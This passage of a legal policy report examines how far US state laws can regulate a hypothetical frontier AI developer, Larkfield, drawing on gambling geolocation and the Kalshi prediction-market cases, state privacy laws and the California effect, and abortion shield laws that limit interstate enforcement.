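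The act exempts bets that a player makes and a business receives within a single state, if that state has authorized them. The state's rules must include age and location checks "reasonably designed" to keep out minors and people in other states. The exemption applies even if the data passes through another state on the way, and a licensed site doesn't automatically lose it when someone slips past a reasonable check. None of the three frontier laws specifies how hard a developer must try to keep its model out of a state, so Larkfield could not be sure that blocking New Yorkers would end its duties there.

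New Jersey built its market around this exemption. It legalized online casino games and poker in February 2013, and the first sites opened that November. Players have to be in New Jersey when they bet but don't have to live there. In 2018 the state won *Murphy v. NCAA*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on state-approved sports betting. Legal sports betting then spread, as Babar (2026) recounts in *Place Your Bets*, and many other states opened online markets with similar location checks.

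### How location checks work and fail

The simplest location check uses the user's internet address, which a website receives automatically. MaxMind, a company that sells location data, has estimated that it can identify the right country more than 99 percent of the time but the right US state only about 80 percent. A user can also hide the address with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays the connection through a computer elsewhere.

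Betting companies therefore use several signals. Their software reads the phone's satellite position and compares it with nearby Wi-Fi networks and cell towers. It also looks for VPNs, location-faking programs, and software that lets someone in another state control a computer in New Jersey. It then compares the player's location with a map of the state's border and repeats the check during play, more often if the player is close to it.

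These checks sometimes block people they should allow. When New Jersey's market opened, they blocked many players who were in the state. Cheaper checks have similar problems. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi instead of complying with the state's age-verification law. It also cut off some users elsewhere, apparently because their phone companies routed traffic through Mississippi.

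Evasion is harder to measure. Lang and colleagues reported in 2025 that after US laws requiring pornography sites to check ages took effect, searches for VPNs rose by about 24 percent and searches for a leading site that did not comply rose by about 48 percent. Searches are not the same as successful evasion, but the second figure suggests that people may switch to a company that ignores the law, a problem that better location checks can't fix.

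Even a fairly accurate location check can apply a state's rules to many people outside it. Suppose Larkfield's check on whether a user is in Illinois is wrong 1 percent of the time. Of its 20 million users, 800,000 are in Illinois, so the check would miss 8,000 people there and apply Illinois's rules to 192,000 people elsewhere. Those errors would hardly matter if Illinois only required an on-screen warning, but missing 8,000 users would be a serious failure if the rule were meant to stop anyone in the state from getting help with a chemical weapon.

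### Prediction markets and their federal regulator

Since 2025, prediction markets have argued that federal regulation exempts them from state gambling law. The largest dispute involves Kalshi, a New York company whose users trade contracts on future events, such as a contract that pays $1 if a team wins a game. Kalshi argues that these contracts are swaps, which are financial contracts that federal law places under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and that states therefore can't require a gambling license. The CFTC agrees. Roughly 20 states are involved in litigation over prediction markets (Levy, 2026, *Federal appeals court panel gives Nevada a win*).

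Kalshi won the first federal appeals court ruling in April 2026, when the Third Circuit sided with it against New Jersey (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*). The next three rulings favored the states. In August the Ninth Circuit held that federal law likely does not preempt Nevada's gambling rules for sports contracts, and Levy reports that Kalshi's sports, entertainment and election contracts were blocked in Nevada. In September the Sixth Circuit ruled unanimously for Ohio and Tennessee, rejecting Kalshi's claim that the contracts count as swaps and holding that states could enforce their gambling laws against them either way (Tupikova, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*). On November 17 the Fourth Circuit ruled 2–1 that Kalshi could not stop Maryland's regulators from pursuing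 enforcement (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*).

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on September 2 to review its loss (NPR, 2026, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*). Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia urged the Court to take the case (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). By November, three petitions about prediction markets were before the Court. Garman warns in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions* that one of them would not let the justices decide whether the federal statute expressly preempts state law. In December, Kalshi asked the Court to deny New Jersey's petition so that lower courts could consider new CFTC rules first (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi Tells Supreme Court New Jersey Petition Is Premature*).

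Meanwhile, the CFTC has tried to stop exchanges from separating their customers by state. One of its regulations requires exchanges' access criteria to be "impartial, transparent, and applied in a non-discriminatory manner" (CustomsMobile, *Access requirements*). On November 5 the agency interpreted this as a bar on restricting access by state. It gave exchanges 30 days to end such restrictions or explain why they couldn't (Halvorsen 2026, *CFTC impartial-access order lands in state-ban fight*). The interpretation does not mention state courts (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Tells Prediction Exchanges to End State Geofencing*).

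Later that month a federal judge in New Mexico ordered Kalshi to block its sports contracts on the lands of four tribes, as ReadWrite's *Judge orders Kalshi to geofence four New Mexico tribes* (2026) reports. Kalshi was then under a court order to separate users by location, a practice its regulator, the CFTC, objected to. It could presumably justify the blocking to the CFTC by citing the order, so the two demands may not truly conflict. But the dispute shows that a government can stop a company from varying its service by location, which is the easiest way to comply with different state laws. Texas tried something similar in its 2021 social media law, which forbids large platforms to censor users because they are in Texas, so a platform that left the state to avoid the law might violate it.

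New York's case against Kalshi is closer to California's position on AI, because New York is the company's home state. A court there may be able to stop the whole business, whereas Nevada can close its own market to Kalshi. Two federal judges declined to protect Kalshi from the New York state-court case (ReadWrite, *CFTC loses second bid to shield Kalshi*, 2026). The state's request for a temporary order failed in November. *Kalshi TRO denial* (Halvorsen, 2026) explains that such an order could have shut the exchange nationwide. The next hearing is in January.

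Frontier developers have a weaker argument than Kalshi for escaping state law. Kalshi can point to a statute that gives a federal agency exclusive jurisdiction over swaps, and three of the four appeals courts still ruled against it. No federal statute gives an agency comparable authority over frontier AI. If Congress created an AI regulator without specifying whether state law still applies, developers could expect similar lawsuits.

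### Geolocation as a constitutional test

In *State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023), the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh say they think courts should decide many disputes over state internet laws by asking whether a service can locate its users. They apply this test to laws on subjects including libel, privacy, captions for deaf users and social media moderation. If a service can identify users' states reliably and cheaply, it can apply the right law to each user or block users in states whose laws it doesn't want to follow. In their view, early rulings such as *Pataki* assumed that online businesses, unlike companies that ship goods, could do neither.

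Goldsmith and Volokh published this argument shortly before the Supreme Court decided the pork case. Their follow-up, *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023), finds support for it in the decision. Sorting users by state resembles setting aside pigs for California, and blocking a state resembles leaving its market. Besides paying to locate users, a website has to find out what each state's law requires. A small website might block a state just to avoid paying a lawyer, but a frontier developer with $2 billion in revenue can afford one.

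*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, extends the argument to AI. It criticizes President Trump's order against state AI laws for relying on the *Pataki* view of the internet. Its main evidence that courts no longer hold that view is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring certain pornography sites to verify users' ages. The Court emphasized how much the internet had changed since its decisions of the 1990s and early 2000s. The essay concludes that challenges to state AI laws should depend on evidence that a company can't comply state by state, or that doing so is too burdensome.

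*Paxton* supports that conclusion only indirectly. It was a free speech case about checking users' ages, and the Court did not have to decide how well websites can locate them or what the dormant commerce clause requires. The essay is more persuasive on chatbots than on frontier models. It argues that AI companies can adapt their products to each state, but it doesn't separate rules about the product from rules about how a company trains and protects the model.

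### AI products that already differ by place

The essay also claims that AI companies already customize products by jurisdiction, without naming any. There are several examples:

- In 2018 Google launched a feature that matched users' selfies with faces in museum paintings, but did not offer it in Illinois or Texas. Both states restrict the collection of face data.
- Meta turned off some face filters in the same two states in 2022.
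- OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It returned four weeks later with an age check for Italian users and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.
- Google opened its chatbot Bard in most of the world in May 2023 but did not offer it in the European Union until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised concerns.
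- In 2024 Meta's license for Llama 3.2 withheld the rights to its image-reading models from people and companies based in the European Union.

All five changes concerned who could use a product or what it did for them, and none required a separate frontier model. Only the first two differed between American states, and both involved minor features that a company could switch off. They are good evidence that Larkfield could leave a feature out in Illinois, but they don't show that it could train a model differently for Illinois.

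### Which duties can stop at a state border

Some of the duties in this table are hypothetical, since no frontier law yet regulates training methods or the release of weights.

| Duty | Can it differ by state? | What Larkfield would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop offering the model | Yes, for its own customers | Block accounts and connections in the state |
| Change chatbot features or add warnings | Yes | Use different instructions and filters there |
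| Check users' ages | Yes | Ask only users in the state for proof |
| Delay a release until it finishes certain tests | Partly | Hold the model back there, although the tests cover the same model everywhere |
| Follow rules on training methods | Only with a second model | Train and maintain both |
| Protect the weights from theft | Mostly no | Protect every copy to the strictest standard |
| Follow a safety framework | Mostly no | Run the company under one set of procedures |
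| Keep weights from the public | No | Publish them nowhere |

A developer can control much of a chatbot's behavior without retraining the model. It can give the model different written instructions for users in Florida, or have a separate program check each answer before the user sees it. Both are usually much cheaper than a new training run. If Larkfield did retrain the model, and the result counted as a substantially modified version, it might need another transparency report under California's SB 53. Each version would also need its own testing, because a change meant to make the chatbot less flattering could affect other behavior.

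Larkfield can locate its own subscribers but not everyone who uses its model. If a company in New Jersey builds the model into a tutoring app, Larkfield's servers may connect only to the app company's computers, even when the student is in Chicago. Gambling regulators deal with this by licensing each operator and making it check its own players. Larkfield could require business customers to check where their users are, but it would have to trust them to do it.

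State AI laws also don't all use the same test for location. New Jersey's gambling rules depend on where the player is, while Colorado's 2024 AI law covered state residents, including those traveling elsewhere. A phone's position shows only where someone is now, so for a law like Colorado's, Larkfield would also need a billing address or other proof of residence.

**Training.** Suppose New York required a training method that no other state did. Training a separate model for New York would cost Larkfield $300 million, and its customers there bring in $200 million a year. Even if the model cost nothing to run, it would lose money in its first year, and Larkfield might replace it soon afterward. It would be cheaper to use New York's method for every state, if customers elsewhere accepted the result, or to leave New York. A betting company rarely faces this choice because it can install the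 same software in each state and change the settings.

Varying security by state makes even less sense for model weights. Larkfield could guard the computers that serve Illinois more carefully than those that serve Ohio, but both would hold the same weights. A thief would attack the Ohio computers and could then use the model against people in Illinois.

A safety framework presents a similar problem. Larkfield could add a New York appendix with the extra detail the state requires. But the framework also covers how managers decide that a model has become dangerous and how the company uses its models internally. When an engineer in San Francisco runs an unreleased model, there is no New York user to locate.

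Goldsmith and Volokh's test still helps New York and Illinois defend these duties, because under it a company can comply by blocking a state's users. Larkfield could block users in New York, as PokerStars blocked users in Washington. The test is of little help in California, because blocking Californians would not move Larkfield's headquarters out of the state. But California can still rely on its authority over managers who work there.

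An AI developer's withdrawal from a state protects residents less than a gambling site's does. Someone who can't gamble online in Washington is less likely to lose money gambling. If Larkfield blocked everyone in Illinois, the New York user could still make a chemical weapon with its model and release it in Chicago. Illinois's safety framework and audit requirements would no longer apply to Larkfield, but the danger would remain. A state worried about catastrophic risk therefore has reason to want a developer to stay and follow its rules, but if the state is small, losing access to its market may be a weak threat to the developer.

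**Published weights.** A developer that publishes its model's weights has even less control over where the model is used. It could block downloads from New York, but someone in Ohio could copy the files to another website within minutes. A license like Meta's for Llama 3.2 gives the company a legal claim against people who break its terms, but the company can't delete the model from their computers. If New York later found the model dangerous, a court could order Larkfield to take down its own copy, but people in every state could keep using the copies they already had.

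## How one state's rule becomes a national practice: data privacy

Companies sometimes follow a state's rule everywhere, even when they could follow it only in that state. In 2004 California began requiring commercial websites to post a privacy policy if they collected Californians' personal information. Many large sites already had one. The rest could have shown a policy only to visitors from California, but it was easier to post it for everyone. People in Ohio could then read the policies too, although Ohio had no such law and California had claimed no power over websites' dealings with Ohioans.

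### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel called this kind of influence the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He argued that trade can pull rules up toward those of a strict state with a large market, though many people expected it to make governments weaken their rules to attract business. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an essay that grew out of his book, describes this upward pull as a "race to the top."

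Car exhaust standards are the classic example. Carmakers didn't want to lose California's buyers, so they built cleaner cars, and other states adopted California's standards. Federal law helped by letting only California set its own standards for new cars. Other states had to choose between California's standards and the national ones, so carmakers never faced fifty different standards. Evans's *Book Review* (2018) of Vogel's later work on California adds that the state had created expert agencies and invested in research.

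The law professor Anu Bradford set out the conditions more exactly in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), about the European Union's influence on the rest of the world. The market must be so large that companies would rather obey than leave. The regulator needs the expertise and legal power to enforce its rules, and the will to make them stricter than other governments'. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, unlike investors, who can take their money elsewhere. Finally, it must be impossible or too expensive for a company to have one version of its product or practices for the strict market and another for everyone else.

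Studies of pollution rules suggest that the last condition matters a great deal. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence of the effect in developing countries' exports of cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, compared total spending on reducing pollution in US states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence. A car sold in California has to meet the state's standard wherever it was built, but a factory in Ohio can sell its goods there without meeting California's limits on factory smoke.

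### Twenty-four privacy laws

California passed the first general state privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, in 2018. Twenty-four states now have one, up from 20 at the start of 2026, according to American Legal Blogger's *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (2026). Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) reports that the newest laws will take effect in Louisiana, Oklahoma and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028. The total appears to include Florida, which some counts leave out because its law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

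*The State of Privacy* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, compares 21 state privacy laws. All let people obtain and delete the data that a company holds about them. Most require a company to get consent before using sensitive data, such as health records, but California, Iowa and Utah only let people opt out. Twelve make companies honor a browser setting that opts a person out everywhere at once. Maryland goes further than most by banning the sale of sensitive data altogether.

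Most states modeled their privacy laws on Virginia's rather than California's, even though California has the largest market. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, explains that these states took their structure and definitions from a bill that failed in Washington State and that Virginia then enacted in 2021. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, attributed this to lobbying, telling Congress that technology companies had drafted the original model and promoted Virginia's version in other states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Crenshaw (2026) calls it a "consensus" approach and complains about the cost of the stricter rules in California and Maryland. California's frontier AI law has had more influence on other states than its privacy law, since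 New York and Illinois copied it.

### Where the privacy laws stop

The California act protects the state's residents even when they are traveling. It exempts collecting or selling data if "every aspect of that commercial conduct takes place wholly outside of California," as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 15. Exemptions*. The text on the legislative database LegiPlex sets three conditions: the company collected the data while the person was outside California, no part of the sale took place in the state, and the company sold no data it had collected while the person was there.

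The exception would apply if a Nevada hotel took a visiting Californian's details at the front desk and sold them to an advertiser in Nevada. It would not apply if the hotel also sold a record of what the visitor had viewed on its website from home in Sacramento. Larkfield could rarely use the exception, because part of any sale would probably take place at its San Francisco headquarters. But New Yorkers have no rights against Larkfield under the act, even if it keeps their data in California. SB 53 isn't limited to residents in this way, because its duties concern the company and its models.

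Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires companies to get written consent before they collect face scans and similar data, and lets people sue. It contains no territorial limit, so courts apply the state's usual presumption that a law covers only events that occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois.

Illinois residents' lawsuits against Clearview AI tested whether the state's privacy law could apply to work done elsewhere. The company, based in New York, copied more than three billion photos from the internet, scanned the faces and sold access to a database that could identify a stranger from a picture. Clearview argued that it had done the copying and scanning in New York, and that applying Illinois law there would violate the dormant commerce clause. Willkie (2021), a law firm, reports that an Illinois state court rejected both arguments at an early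 stage. A federal judge did the same in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2022). The judge noted that the plaintiffs lived in Illinois, that the alleged harm and failure to notify them had occurred there, and that Clearview had allegedly signed contracts with hundreds of organizations in the state. Clearview could raise both defenses again after the parties had exchanged evidence.

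Neither did, because Clearview settled. In the state case, brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed in May 2022 to stop giving most private companies and individuals access to the database anywhere in the United States. Three years later, the federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people in the photos a 23 percent stake in the company. Clearview could easily drop its customers in Illinois, as it had said in 2020 it would, but it had no reliable way to remove Illinois residents from the database, because a photo seldom shows where the person in it lives.

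Other companies have won by showing that they did too little in Illinois for the state's law to apply. Microsoft and Amazon obtained a face dataset that IBM had built from online photos, including some of Illinois residents. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that every court to decide the question found that the events had not occurred primarily in Illinois. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Washington Court Finds Illinois BIPA Does Not Apply Outside the State* (2022) describes one of these rulings. Google won a similar case in 2024 before the parties exchanged evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons*. If Larkfield trained a model in Texas on photos that included Illinois faces, these cases would help it, unless it also sold face recognition in Chicago.

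Courts have seldom had to decide how the commerce clause applies to privacy laws. In 2017 a federal judge in California relied partly on the clause to block the state from making a Massachusetts website take down legislators' home addresses. But no court appears to have struck down a general state privacy law on that ground. Attorneys general and state agencies bring most cases under these laws, and companies usually settle. A challenger today would have a harder time than Clearview did, because the judge in Clearview's case ruled before the Supreme Court's pork decision and still had to apply the old rule against regulating commerce wholly outside the state.

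### What companies did

California's data breach law took effect in 2003, when no other state had one. In the fall of 2004, the data broker ChoicePoint discovered that criminals had obtained people's records by posing as customers. In February 2005 it wrote to about 35,000 Californians, as the law required. After protests from other states' attorneys general, it notified about 110,000 people elsewhere. The other states then passed breach laws, the last of them in 2018.

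Companies responded differently to California's 2018 privacy act. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would extend the act's main rights to everyone in the United States. Facebook, now Meta, instead introduced a setting in 2020 that let advertisers restrict how it used data about people in California, and later extended the setting to other states as they passed laws. Microsoft makes most of its money from software and cloud services, so letting more people opt out cost it little. Meta depends on advertising, so it had a strong reason to treat people differently from state to state.

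California also limits some benefits to its residents. Only they can use a state website, opened in January 2026, to ask all registered data brokers to delete their information in one request. From 2027 California will require browsers to offer the browser setting, and a browser company will probably ship the same version everywhere. But websites can still ignore the signal from people in states that don't require them to honor it.

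Illinois's biometric law produced both responses too. Google's Nest cameras don't offer face recognition there, according to ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit by Illinois users over its system for tagging faces in photos, and in November 2021 it shut the system down worldwide, citing uncertain regulation among other concerns. National companies commonly tell every caller that they may record the call, although many states don't require the warning that California law required in *Kearney*.

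### The trillion-dollar estimate

The best-known estimate of these costs comes from the same 2022 ITIF report. ITIF calculated that if every state passed its own privacy law, businesses would lose between $98 billion and $112 billion a year because of other states' laws, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. ITIF receives funding from technology companies and wants Congress to preempt the state laws.

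ITIF estimated the cost of state privacy laws from industries' earnings, not from companies' compliance bills. It counted the privacy restrictions that each state passed from 2003 to 2021, added a share of other states' restrictions, and gave more weight to industries that spend more on software per worker. It then compared these scores with industries' earnings and found that each additional restriction was associated with earnings about 0.39 percent lower. By ITIF's count, California's 2018 act added ten restrictions, so it estimated a loss of 3.9 percent of the $1.19 trillion that California's private industries earned, or about $46 billion a year. ITIF added $32 billion for businesses in other states.

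The count weights every restriction equally, however much it costs to follow. The model controls for the year, the industry and the size of a state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states, which might explain part of the result.

ITIF also checked its estimate of $46 billion a year against a 2019 study for California's attorney general. That study estimated $55 billion for initial compliance, which is mostly a one-time expense, but ITIF cites it as an annual cost. The Buckeye Institute's *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023) describes the $55 billion as about 1.8 percent of the state's output and doesn't call it annual. Over ten years, ITIF's own estimate comes to $460 billion, more than eight times the study's figure.

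The prediction for fifty states depends on how much their laws differ. ITIF's own 2026 report found more agreement than disagreement among them, and Fitzgerald points out that most share a common framework. A company that has built a system for deleting Virginians' data can use it for Kentuckians at little extra cost. The 2019 study put the average cost of initial compliance at $2 million for companies with more than 500 employees and $50,000 for those with fewer than 20. For Larkfield, $2 million would be 0.1 percent of revenue, but $50,000 could hurt a small shop. Complaints about the cost of a patchwork are therefore stronger for privacy, where the laws cover thousands of smaller businesses, than for frontier AI.

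### Why Congress has not replaced the state laws

Members of Congress proposed national privacy laws in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The 2022 bill, which a House committee approved 53–2, came closest to passing. It was a compromise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill would have overridden the general privacy laws of the five states that had them, but kept 16 categories of state law and several specific statutes, including Illinois's biometric law. It would also have let people sue companies, after a two-year delay. California's leaders still objected to losing parts of their law, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, never brought the bill to a vote in the full House.

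According to Kerry, the 2024 bill failed for several reasons besides preemption. Its Republican sponsor in the House dropped a civil rights section that other Republicans disliked, and lost support from Democrats and advocacy groups. Senator Ted Cruz opposed letting people sue. House Republican leaders did not want the bill at all.

House Republicans wrote the 2026 bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. It would preempt state laws related to its provisions and would not let people sue. At a June hearing described in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Representative Gus Bilirakis said that Americans' protection now depends on which state they are in. Representative Frank Pallone answered that under the bill, Marylanders would lose their ban on selling sensitive data and Californians would lose one-step deletion. Fitzgerald said EPIC had accepted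 preemption in the two earlier bills because their rules were largely stronger than the states'. Hawaii has no general privacy law, but its consumer protection office opposed the bill because it would stop the state from passing stronger rules later, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026). By September, the chance of a law that year was "vanishingly small," a privacy expert told Quinlan (2026) in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*.

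Delay has made a compromise harder because each new state law gives another group of officials a law to defend. Colorado's attorney general was willing to accept preemption if the federal rules were at least as strong as Colorado's, Kerry writes, but the lawmakers who most want preemption are usually the least willing to offer rules that strong. For frontier AI, Congress would so far have to displace only three laws, which are very similar.

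### A published document has no separate state versions

A safety framework meets Bradford's last condition better than most privacy rights do. Larkfield can delete a Californian's data and keep a Texan's, but it can't publish a detailed framework for New York without letting Texans read it, and writing a vaguer one for the other states wouldn't benefit the company. Companies therefore tend to follow the most demanding disclosure rule nationwide.

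A state with a small market can still change national practice if its rule is cheap to follow. Suppose Larkfield's $2 billion in revenue were spread across the states by population, with about $4 million coming from Vermont and about $230 million from California. If Vermont required an extra chapter that cost $50,000 to write, Larkfield would write it, and everyone could read it. Larkfield would leave Vermont if the state required a $20 million audit, but it would pay for the same audit to keep its customers in California.

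The document spreads this way, but the legal duty to follow it doesn't. Texas can't fine Larkfield under SB 53 for skipping a promised test. But Texas, like every other state, bans deceptive business practices, and its attorney general could argue that the framework misled Texans. Federal and state officials have sued companies for breaking the promises in their privacy policies since the late 1990s, long before most states had a general privacy law. It would be harder to show that a safety framework deceived consumers, because few of them read it before they subscribe.

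California has therefore set a national minimum for disclosure, but it can't stop Illinois from adding an audit, and other states decide how aggressively to use what Larkfield publishes. Writing the strictest law also doesn't make a state the toughest enforcer. Illinois's biometric law is stricter than Texas's, but Texas's attorney general obtained $1.4 billion from Meta over face recognition in 2024, more than twice what Illinois users had received. California has more control over what Larkfield does inside its offices, but this is because the company is headquartered there, not because of the California effect.

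### When two large states disagree

A company can satisfy every state by following the strictest rule only if that rule doesn't require something another state forbids. If Texas forbade Larkfield to reveal a test result that California required it to publish, Larkfield might be able to comply with both states by using the redactions California allows. Texas would also have to defend its ban against a First Amendment challenge, since it would restrict the publication of truthful information. It would have a better chance if the ban covered only details that could help someone build a weapon.

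States are more likely to contradict each other over what a chatbot tells its users. Larkfield could use different settings for each state, as Meta does for advertising data.

The California effect would break down for rules about training. Suppose California required Larkfield to remove certain virology papers from its training data, and Texas banned the sale of models whose developers had removed lawful scientific material. Based on its share of the population, Texas would bring Larkfield about $180 million a year. If a second model cost $300 million, Larkfield would probably leave Texas unless a court struck down one of the laws, and everyone else would get the model trained to California's rule. But if enough other states copied Texas's law for it to cover $900 million of Larkfield's revenue, a second model would be worth building, and the country would have two standards.

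## When one state refuses to help enforce another's law: abortion shield laws

A state that has fined a company still has to collect the money. If Larkfield keeps its cash in San Francisco, Illinois needs help from a California court, and California may not want to give it. The states' fiercest disputes over this kind of help concern abortion. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion, and 13 states now ban it throughout pregnancy. Other states have passed shield laws, which forbid their officials and courts to help punish doctors who mail abortion pills to patients in states with bans.

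### Judgments, statutes and fines

Article IV of the Constitution, as printed in the Constitution Annotated's *States’ Relations* (2017), requires each state to give "Full Faith and Credit" to every other state's public acts, records and judicial proceedings. The clause treats all three alike, but the Supreme Court has made the duty much stronger for court judgments than for statutes.

A state must normally enforce another state's final judgment, even if it strongly disagrees with the result. *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908) began with a gamble on cotton prices in Mississippi, where such gambling was a crime. One side won a judgment in Missouri, and the Supreme Court held that Mississippi had to enforce it, even though the Missouri court had misunderstood Mississippi law. A defendant who never took part in the first case can still object that that court lacked personal jurisdiction.

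States owe much less deference to each other's statutes than to each other's court judgments. In a 1939 case, an employee of a Massachusetts company was injured while working temporarily in California. Massachusetts law made its own compensation scheme the only remedy, but the Supreme Court let California apply its own law because the injury happened there. A California court therefore doesn't have to adopt Illinois's audit requirement. But if an Illinois court has already awarded damages because Larkfield skipped an audit, a California court can't reopen the case over disagreement with that requirement.

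Courts treat fines differently. In 1888 the Supreme Court refused to help Wisconsin collect penalties from a Louisiana insurance company that had not filed required reports with Wisconsin's insurance commissioner. Courts still use the test from *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) to decide whether another state's law is penal in this sense. In that case, a New York statute made company directors personally liable for the company's debts if they signed a false statement about its finances. A creditor won a judgment of about $100,000 against a director and tried to collect in Maryland, whose courts refused because they considered the statute penal. The Supreme Court ruled for the creditor, explaining that a law is penal if it punishes an offense against the public, but not if it gives a private remedy to a person injured by the wrong.

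A judgment isn't penal merely because the government is collecting it. In 1935 the Court extended full faith and credit to a judgment for unpaid taxes. But a $1 million fine for missing Illinois's 72-hour reporting deadline would look a lot like Wisconsin's penalties, and California could probably refuse to collect it even without a shield law. California would have to enforce the Illinois victim's $10 million award, because it compensates a person for an injury.

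### Extradition and people who never fled

Another clause of Article IV requires a state to hand over a person who is charged with a crime in another state and has fled from justice. Ohio's governor once refused to surrender a man accused of helping an enslaved woman escape from Kentucky. The Supreme Court held in 1861 that the governor had a duty to surrender him but that no federal court could enforce it. The Court overruled the second part of that decision in 1987, so federal courts can now order a governor to comply.

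The duty to extradite applies only to people who were in the state seeking them and then left it. In 1903 the Court freed a man in New York whom Tennessee wanted, because he had not been in Tennessee when the alleged crimes took place. The man in Holmes's 1911 case could not use that defense, because he had carried out part of his fraud in Michigan.

Nearly all states have adopted a uniform law that also lets a governor surrender someone who acted at home and caused a crime in another state. New York's shield law removes that option in abortion cases, unless the other state alleges in writing that the accused was in that state at the time of the crime and then fled. This part of the shield law is easy to defend because the Constitution never required New York to offer that option.

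### What shield laws do

Eight states have laws that specifically protect providers who prescribe to patients in states with bans, according to Dee Dee Henderson (2026), in *Abortion Shield Laws Face GOP Push at the Supreme Court*. The laws vary, but Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama list common features in their *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint*, which asks the Supreme Court to strike down three of the laws. According to the motion, the laws block extradition, forbid officials to cooperate with investigators from other states, and bar recognition of certain judgments. They also protect doctors' medical licenses and insurance, and often let doctors mail pills almost anonymously, which makes it harder to work out whom to sue.

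Some shield laws also allow countersuits. A doctor who loses a case in Texas, or just has to defend one, can sue in their home state to recover damages and legal costs from the person responsible for the case.

Shield laws have allowed many abortions that other states prohibit. Henderson cites an estimate by the Guttmacher Institute, a research group, that providers supplied 91,000 abortions by telehealth to people in states with total bans in 2025, including 9,350 in Louisiana. In its own filing, Louisiana puts the number there at about 1,000 a month. Either figure suggests that Louisiana's ban has little effect on doctors who stay out of the state.

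### The cases against Margaret Carpenter

In December 2024 Texas sued Dr. Margaret Carpenter, who practices in New Paltz, New York, for prescribing abortion pills by telehealth to a woman near Dallas and for practicing medicine in Texas without a license. Carpenter did not respond, and in February 2025 a Texas judge entered a default judgment that ordered her to pay $100,000 and to stop prescribing the pills to Texans. Fees brought the total to $113,000.

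Texas then had to collect in New York. New York's quick procedure for registering other states' judgments excludes default judgments, so Texas sent a motion to the clerk of Ulster County, where Carpenter practices. "I have refused this filing and will refuse any similar filings," the acting clerk, Taylor Bruck, said in a statement quoted in The Texas Tribune's *NY county clerk refuses to file Texas’ fine for doctor* (2025).

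Texas tried again in July, and Bruck refused again. Texas sued Bruck but did not challenge the shield law's constitutionality. It argued that the law did not mention county clerks and that the judgment did not state that Carpenter had been in New York when she prescribed the pills. In October Justice David Gandin rejected both arguments. The law forbids all local government employees from using public resources to help impose liability for "legally protected health activity," and Gandin found that Carpenter's conduct fell "squarely within" that definition, as Bloomberg Law's *NY Judge Rejects Texas’ Efforts to Collect Abortion Pill Fine* (2025) reports.

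The ruling leaves the constitutional question open. Gandin refused to let New York's attorney general join the case, on the ground that nobody was challenging the law's constitutionality. Texas and the attorney general appealed, and the appeals were pending in April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas v. Bruck*.

If a court reaches the question, it will probably have to decide whether the Texas judgment is penal. Texas has a weak case that it isn't, because the state itself sued, the statute sets a minimum penalty of $100,000 whatever the harm, and none of the money compensates the patient. But if the judgment isn't penal, the clerk's refusal will be hard to defend. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not avoid enforcing an Alabama wrongful-death judgment by closing its courts to such claims. Telling a clerk not to accept the papers has much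 the same effect.

In January 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted Carpenter over pills that a teenager's mother had allegedly ordered for her. Louisiana's governor asked New York to extradite Carpenter, and Governor Hochul refused in February. Louisiana later tried to extradite Remy Coeytaux, a doctor in California, and Governor Gavin Newsom refused too. Both doctors are safe from Louisiana's prosecutors while they stay in their home states, but they risk arrest if they travel to Louisiana or to a state whose governor would hand them over.

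Louisiana therefore probably has the power to make the rule and to hear the case, but not to enforce the result in New York.

### Private lawsuits may get further

Texas has since turned to private plaintiffs. Under House Bill 7, in force since December 4, 2025, individuals can sue anyone who makes, prescribes or mails abortion pills for use in Texas, and can win at least $100,000 per violation. The woman who was pregnant and certain relatives keep the whole award, while other plaintiffs keep a tenth and give the rest to charity. The law also tries to protect plaintiffs from countersuits in shield states.

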